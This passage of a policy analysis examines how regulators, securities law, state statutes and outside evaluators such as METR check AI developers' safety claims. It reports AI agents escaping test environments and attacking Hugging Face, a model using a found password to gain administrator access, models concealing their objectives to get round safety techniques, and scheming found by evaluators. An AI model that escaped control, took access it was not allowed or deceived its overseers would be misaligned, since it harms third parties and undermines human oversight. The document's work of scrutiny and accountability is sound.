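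The reasonable-basis rule helps with some claims that are harder to measure. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias, and the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this. In both cases, the FTC could act without determining how well the products performed. The DoNotPay case is relevant to developers who compare their models with human professionals, though most of them have at least run some tests.

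### Rytr and the investigation of 2026

On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside one of its earlier AI orders. It had brought the case in September 2024 against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, including one that produced reviews and testimonials. The FTC argued that users could fill the internet with fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the FTC withdrew the order because the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5 and the order burdened AI innovation without helping consumers. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the FTC to review its existing orders for such burdens.

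The withdrawal has limited bearing on false claims, because Rytr was accused of supplying a tool that others could misuse, not of exaggerating what the tool could do. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. Deception is a separate charge, and the FTC finalised the Workado order in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan. Still, the Rytr decision shows how easily enforcement priorities can change. Only two commissioners, both Republicans, made the decision, as the other three seats were empty, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

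The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises the early coverage, which reported that the FTC was looking into unfair or deceptive acts but described no specific conduct.

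On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the agency planned to make senior executives testify. With those documents, investigators could compare a frontier developer's public claims about its safeguards with what its staff recorded when the safeguards failed, which is a comparison an auditor would also want to make.

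Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the FTC's investigation also included METR, an outside evaluator. If the agency wants METR's evidence, it could learn a great deal about how well the companies' claims match what outsiders saw. If it suspects METR of wrongdoing, other evaluators may become more reluctant to publish.

### What the SEC checks

Companies that raise money from investors are also subject to securities laws. The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact, and misleading omissions, in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC has to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, though for some related charges it only has to show carelessness.

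The law is much stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if that document contained a material untruth or a misleading omission when it took effect, without having to show that the company knew. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. This gives the banks a financial reason to question what the company writes, and supporters of the existing law can fairly count that as a form of outside checking. The bankers and lawyers who do this work interview managers and read contracts, but they do not normally test AI models.

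SEC staff also read registration statements and ask companies to fix gaps and contradictions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard cover notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that telling anyone otherwise is a crime. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed after three weeks of revisions, carries the same notice. When Anthropic filed a confidential draft in June 2026, it announced that it would have the option to go public "after the SEC completes its review", which could give a casual reader the impression that the SEC verifies the contents.

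A registration statement also contains an independent accounting firm's opinion, but only on the financial statements. The accountants check whether the company recorded its revenue properly, not whether its models are safe.

### People hidden behind the AI

The SEC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges.

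Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had passed off another company's technology as its own. The SEC also found that Presto later claimed its in-house version removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it.

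Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million partly by telling investors that AI completed more than 90% of purchases without human help. They said the true rate was effectively zero and that contract workers overseas placed the orders by hand.

These cases show that the antifraud laws can apply to exaggerated capability claims, even from a private company like Nate. Investigators could establish the facts in these cases from contracts, staffing records and internal messages. With a frontier developer, however, the model usually exists and does the work, and the dispute is about how well or how safely it performs. The Presto and Nate cases are more like disputes over a developer's claims about its own conduct, such as having run every test its safety framework requires, where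 the evidence is also in internal records.

### Anthropic's prospectus as a safety document

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

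Anthropic concedes in its SEC filing that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

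Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". This warning bears more directly on the system cards, because any claim that alignment risk is very low depends on those measurements.

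Securities law encourages this kind of candour, but it also encourages companies to list everything. A company that omits a risk may have to compensate shareholders if the risk comes true, but it seldom gets into trouble for listing too many. The warnings are therefore mostly about what "could" happen. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far more informative. Mills called the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing the danger down quite a lot.

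The filing's most specific safety claim concerns AI research that speeds itself up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for this, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains two ways the company can reach it. One is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

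Anthropic changed its account of the threshold twice in about two weeks:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| 2 November | It had in fact missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. |

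The amendment of 2 November also included the company's third-quarter results, and Rijo (2026) noted the new safety text alongside them in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The day before the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

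This is good evidence for relying on existing law. Anthropic had to keep its registration statement accurate until the shares went on sale, and investors and the public learned something the company had not announced through its usual safety channels.

No regulator or accountant verified Anthropic's November determination. METR had reviewed an earlier risk report under terms that let Anthropic redact non-public information, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July. The determination rests on forecasts, and Zinner points out that the public has too little of the evidence behind them to judge it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

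A company could mislead investors by overstating how much its research is speeding up, which would make it look more valuable, or by understating it, which would hide a risk. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A shareholder who suspected a misstatement would struggle to prove it. Federal law generally pauses the exchange of evidence in such suits until a judge rules that the complaint is strong enough to proceed, so the shareholder would have to explain convincingly why the forecasts were wrong before seeing them.

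### Regulators of narrow products

Some federal agencies check claims about AI before a product goes on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. A company that wants to sell software for spotting strokes on brain scans must tell the FDA the software's intended use and submit evidence that it works for that use. FDA staff mostly review the company's studies rather than run the software themselves, but they can judge the studies fairly well because doctors can confirm which patients had a stroke.

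The FDA's authority depends largely on how the maker intends a product to be used. It usually does not cover a general-purpose model that its developer does not market for diagnosis, even if millions of people ask the model about their symptoms. Road safety regulators can investigate a self-driving system and collect reports of its crashes, but they have no reason to examine the rest of an AI company's claims.

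### Is it enough to punish false claims?

The FTC and the SEC usually act after a company has made a false claim, which is an obvious weakness. Supporters reply that the threat of punishment deters false claims. Companies must have evidence for their claims before they advertise them, and directors who could be sued over a prospectus have good reason to read it closely. The threat probably makes companies more careful about statements of fact, but its effect depends on how likely they are to be caught, and few outsiders have enough access to frontier models to catch them.

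Financial reporting is the natural comparison, but it gives little support to those who would rely on laws against false statements. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies liable for false registration statements, but it also required independent accountants to certify the accounts. Congress evidently did not think liability was enough to make the numbers trustworthy. Supporters could answer that nobody knows how to check alignment as well as accountants can check revenue. That is a serious objection to AI auditing, but the same difficulty would make it harder to prove in court that a safety claim was false.

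Punishment also works less well when the harm could be enormous. A company cannot compensate people for a loss many times larger than everything it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These laws also protect particular audiences. The FTC must show that a claim matters to consumers, and Section 11 covers only buyers whose shares are worth less than they cost in the offering. If an escaped AI agent breaks into someone's computer, the victim may be neither a customer nor a shareholder. A developer could also argue that a system card is a scientific report, not an advertisement, though the FTC would have a good answer if the company uses the card to win customers. Other laws fill some of the gaps by making it a crime to knowingly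 lie to a federal agency such as CAISI about a material fact, and by letting a competitor sue if it loses business because of false advertising. Rival developers have the expertise and computing power to test each other's capability claims, but they may hesitate to dispute benchmark results when their own could be challenged in the same way.

Careful wording gives companies further protection. "Very low risk" is an opinion, and "we expect" introduces a forecast. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it proves wrong. Investors can still sue if the company did not believe the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that made it misleading. Under that rule, a developer could be liable if it called a risk very low and left out its own safety team's written objections. Congress has also given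 public companies a safe harbour against private suits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. It does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic had less protection for the forecasts in its prospectus than it will have for those in later reports. Honest mistakes are harder to pursue under these laws, because a company can sincerely believe the results of a badly run test and an investigator may find no lie.

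Neither agency runs tests of frontier models. Supporters can point out that the FTC did not need an AI laboratory to win the Workado case, and that it can hire experts or ask CAISI for help. For some claims, subpoenas are better than tests, because the best evidence of what a company knew is in its own files. But investigators have to know what to ask for. If a developer used a flawed method to test whether its model would help build a weapon, its files might show only that everyone followed the method.

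Politics can also affect which cases enforcers choose to bring. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps shape the administration's AI policy and also helps decide whether to bring cases against AI companies. Supporters might say that this dual role gives the FTC better information about incidents and more leverage over the companies. It may also make a decision to bring or drop a case look political even when the decision is sound.

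Even a well-run enforcement agency does not examine most claims, and it rarely announces that a claim was true. The FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for information about ChatGPT in 2023, and two years later it had announced no result. Customers could not tell whether investigators had found the company's statements accurate, found too little evidence to bring a case, or moved on to other work.

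## What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the state. Congress has passed nothing comparable. From 2028, Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. State attorneys general can also sue under older consumer protection laws, much as the FTC can. The attorneys general of California and Florida have sued OpenAI.

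### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law would not normally cover a false score on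 a benchmark of freelance work or a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses third parties to assess risk. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so commitments that used to be voluntary are now enforceable. However, companies still write their own commitments and can comply more easily if they keep them vague.

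SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, because the law requires neither outside testing nor an audit. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

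Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A legislative analysis lists the harm requirement among the changes that narrowed the bill. An AI agent could therefore escape from a test and break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it.

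SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so the public won't see them. The exemption also covers the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the same office, by default every three months. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

### California's ban on false safety claims

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless claim can still violate it.

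This ban fills some of the gaps in federal law. The attorney general does not have to show that a customer or shareholder relied on the statement, and the ban covers more than advertisements and the documents that SB 53 requires. If Anthropic's statement that it had tested Sonnet 5 "as outlined in our RSP" were materially false, and the company had no reasonable basis for it, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable.

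One reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but large developers can't stay silent altogether because their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office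 would not say whether it was investigating. SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue, so the Midas Project could not use the law to have a court decide what OpenAI's framework required.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

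New York also requires a form of registration: before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, information about its owners. The state can use the contact details after an incident, but it does not vet the company's safety claims at this stage.

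New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California does. The two states define these incidents in much the same way, so New York's shorter deadline applies to a similarly narrow set of events.

A new office inside the department will administer the law. It can write rules, so New York can require more without passing another law. For example, the office might specify how much detail a summary of test results must contain, but it probably could not add an audit requirement that legislators left out. Large developers will pay a share of the cost of administering the disclosure statements, which will give the office at least some income of its own.

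The office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

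### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, after the state's House passed it 110–0. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the laws in California and New York. Developers will have to report critical incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

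Starting a year later, every large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue, will have to hire an independent third party to audit it annually. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. That presumably rules out owning its shares but not accepting a fee for the audit. Illinois will not license auditors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Accounting firms, law firms and AI evaluators might therefore all compete for the work.

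The auditor assesses the developer's compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. For example, a framework might require staff to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and a senior manager to approve the results before release. An auditor could look for the test records, compare their dates with the release date and interview the manager.

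This kind of audit does not establish that a test was adequate, because a developer complies by running the test its framework calls for, even if that test is easy. Auditors also have no obvious reason to examine advertised benchmark scores that the framework does not use.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists access, reporting, record-keeping and publication among the matters the audit provisions cover. Access will largely determine how useful the audits are, because auditors cannot tell from published documents alone whether staff did what the documents describe.

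The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, and the report also goes to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general, not the auditor, can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Publication may matter more to the company than the fines, because customers, insurers and reporters can read any bad findings left unredacted, even if the state never sues.

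### The three laws against the six questions

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the body's duty? | The state must review incident reports. No one has to check safety claims. | The new office must run the law, but has no general duty to verify claims. | Yes, for the auditor, from 2028, but only for compliance |
| Can it compel access? | Developers must file reports. Seeing more takes an investigation. | Developers must register and file reports. | The act has rules on access for the audit. |
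| Does it measure for itself? | No | No | Not necessarily. An auditor can check compliance without testing a model. |
| Does it compare the result with what the company said? | Only if the attorney general looks into a statement | Only if an enforcer looks into a statement | Yes, for claims about following the framework |
| Does it publish? | Companies publish their own reports. The state publishes combined incident information. | Companies publish their own reports. | A summary and a redacted audit report |
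| Does anything follow if the claim was false? | A fine of up to $1 million, if the claim is one that the ban covers | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the law | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the law |

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over what its AI agents did during testing. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack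 only when Hugging Face told it.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Comparing a company's public account with what it told the state in private is close to what an auditor would do. The gap does not by itself prove deception. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and a court would want to know whether OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of the incidents, since the known attacks do not seem to have injured anyone.

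Bonta is suing under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants the court to order the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to stop the alleged practices, give up profits from them and each pay $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California courts counted roughly 240,000 violations in a case about misleading marketing of Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh, and the penalty came to about $302 million.

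OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case is less than three weeks old, and the allegations are unproven.

The suit also shows how far a company can resist a state investigator. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A judge can order OpenAI to hand over more, but new models will probably come out before the state learns what happened with the old ones.

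### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The state alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and assured users that ChatGPT was safe even though the chatbot encouraged self-harm and violence. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court.

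On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from offering it to minors in Florida. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and argues that OpenAI has itself publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

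A judge could compare OpenAI's assurances with its records, as in California. The request about new models goes much further than correcting a false claim. If the court granted it, someone would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail and who is qualified to provide one, and a county circuit court has no obvious expertise in either question.

### Patchwork rules and thin technical staff

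Supporters of state action can point out that these laws exist and that one state's law can benefit the whole country, since people in any state can read a framework that California makes a company publish. Having several enforcers also makes it less likely that they all lose interest at once. Bonta, a Democrat, and Uthmeier, a Republican, can each bring a case without the FTC's permission.

Levi and colleagues describe the laws as an "emerging patchwork". A developer must report an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It must also deal with different agencies in each state, file ownership details in New York and Illinois, and hire an auditor for Illinois. Industry groups including TechNet opposed California's SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

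The objection that state laws create a patchwork looks fairly weak so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that the three states use the same core template. A company can satisfy all three states' deadlines by meeting the shortest one. California and New York can also accept compliance with suitable federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own. The objection would be stronger if other states required audits to conflicting standards. Congress could override all three laws, and one draft bill would do so for three years.

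The shortage of technical staff is a more serious problem. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's financial regulator is better prepared to examine banks than AI models. None of these laws sets up a state laboratory for testing frontier models. If a developer says its model poses little risk of helping someone make a weapon, state officials will usually have to trust the developer, hire an expert or ask a federal agency.

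States need less technical skill to check what a company did, and its employees can tell investigators which records to request. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents from retaliation if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Their reports to the state give it some of the expertise it lacks at no charge, but legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill. An outside tester under contract to a developer who knows that a safety claim is false may therefore have less protection for reporting it than the company's staff.

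## What outside evaluators have found

The technical skill that state regulators lack is concentrated in a few small organisations, most of them nonprofits, and one British government institute. These evaluators have no legal power over American AI companies and depend on them for any information that isn't public. Even so, in 2026 they corrected some of the companies' public claims.

### Who the evaluators are

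The most prominent outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the Berkeley nonprofit that tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. On its home page, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in testing whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own goals and hide this from the people in charge. In 2025 Apollo found an early version of Claude Opus 4 so prone to deception that it advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version.

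SecureBio, another nonprofit, works on biological risks. Anthropic uses METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

METR raises money from donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment from Anthropic for its study of the company this autumn but did accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data. The tokens are worth money, so anyone judging METR's independence can reasonably take them into account.

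### Who controls access and publication

The terms of this work vary by project and have changed quickly. METR's first outside review of an Anthropic risk report dates from October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR was pleased with the exercise but warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

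In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. They let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but "had no editorial control", according to METR's description in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR declared that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Such a declaration takes little effort and is very useful, because readers otherwise can't tell a minor deletion from one that removed the main evidence.

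OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its safeguards. Rein and Kaufman had deep access for three weeks, and their *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports weaknesses in how the company monitored its own AI agents as of July.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members have company hardware and desks and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to the same report. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

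Giving up a veto is a real concession, but a company that can still redact findings can decide how much of the reasoning the public sees. Of METR's two sets of findings about Anthropic this autumn, Anthropic could have vetoed the first but did not change it, while it redacted most of the best evidence from the second.

### Reviews that changed the documents

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found faults in it (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published reviews of both versions so that readers could see what had changed.

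In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it fully automated it.

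METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It also relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. Anthropic sent METR a revised text, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match.

A single miscounted survey answer is a minor error, but it suggests that someone has to compare the summary with the raw responses to find errors of this kind. Readers of the published report could not do that because they had only the summary.

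### Low risk, for a different reason

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with aims its developer did not intend causes a catastrophe while doing important work. The most capable model the report covered was an internal one, called only "Model 2", which Anthropic judged slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5.

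Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its claim of low risk on eight supporting claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all of their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed. If they do have it, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore doesn't depend on any single protection, but by Anthropic's own account some of the protections are weak.

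Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, because METR had arranged the work before the company offered employee-like access.

The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or to Anthropic's success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

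The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating itself because it affects whether later models are likely to be safe too. Good training and close monitoring by Anthropic, if they were what made these models safe, might also keep the next one safe. But if the models were safe because they weren't yet capable of much harm, that protection shrinks with every improvement, and the rating is little evidence of the next model's safety. By the time METR's review appeared on 20 October, the models it described were at least three months old, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.

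Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report also made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As with the survey, the published version alone gave a slightly more favorable picture than both versions together.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. After the company commented on a draft, METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all its conclusions. This is decent evidence that METR will criticise a company that could veto its review, and that Anthropic will tolerate the criticism. It is weaker evidence about how companies use vetoes in general, because the public is unlikely to hear about a review that a company vetoes.

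### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's second piece of work concerned Anthropic's statement in the August report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling is one way to reach the threshold for self-accelerating research in Anthropic's safety framework. A reader who knew this would have taken the statement to mean that the company was still below that threshold.

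The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

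The public sentence was arguably true, since Anthropic's best guess was slightly below the threshold of two. But it left out how close the company thought it was and how uncertain it was. METR caught the omission because it had both the public and nonpublic versions. Reading the public version carefully or testing the models Anthropic sells would not have revealed it. In its review of that part of the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

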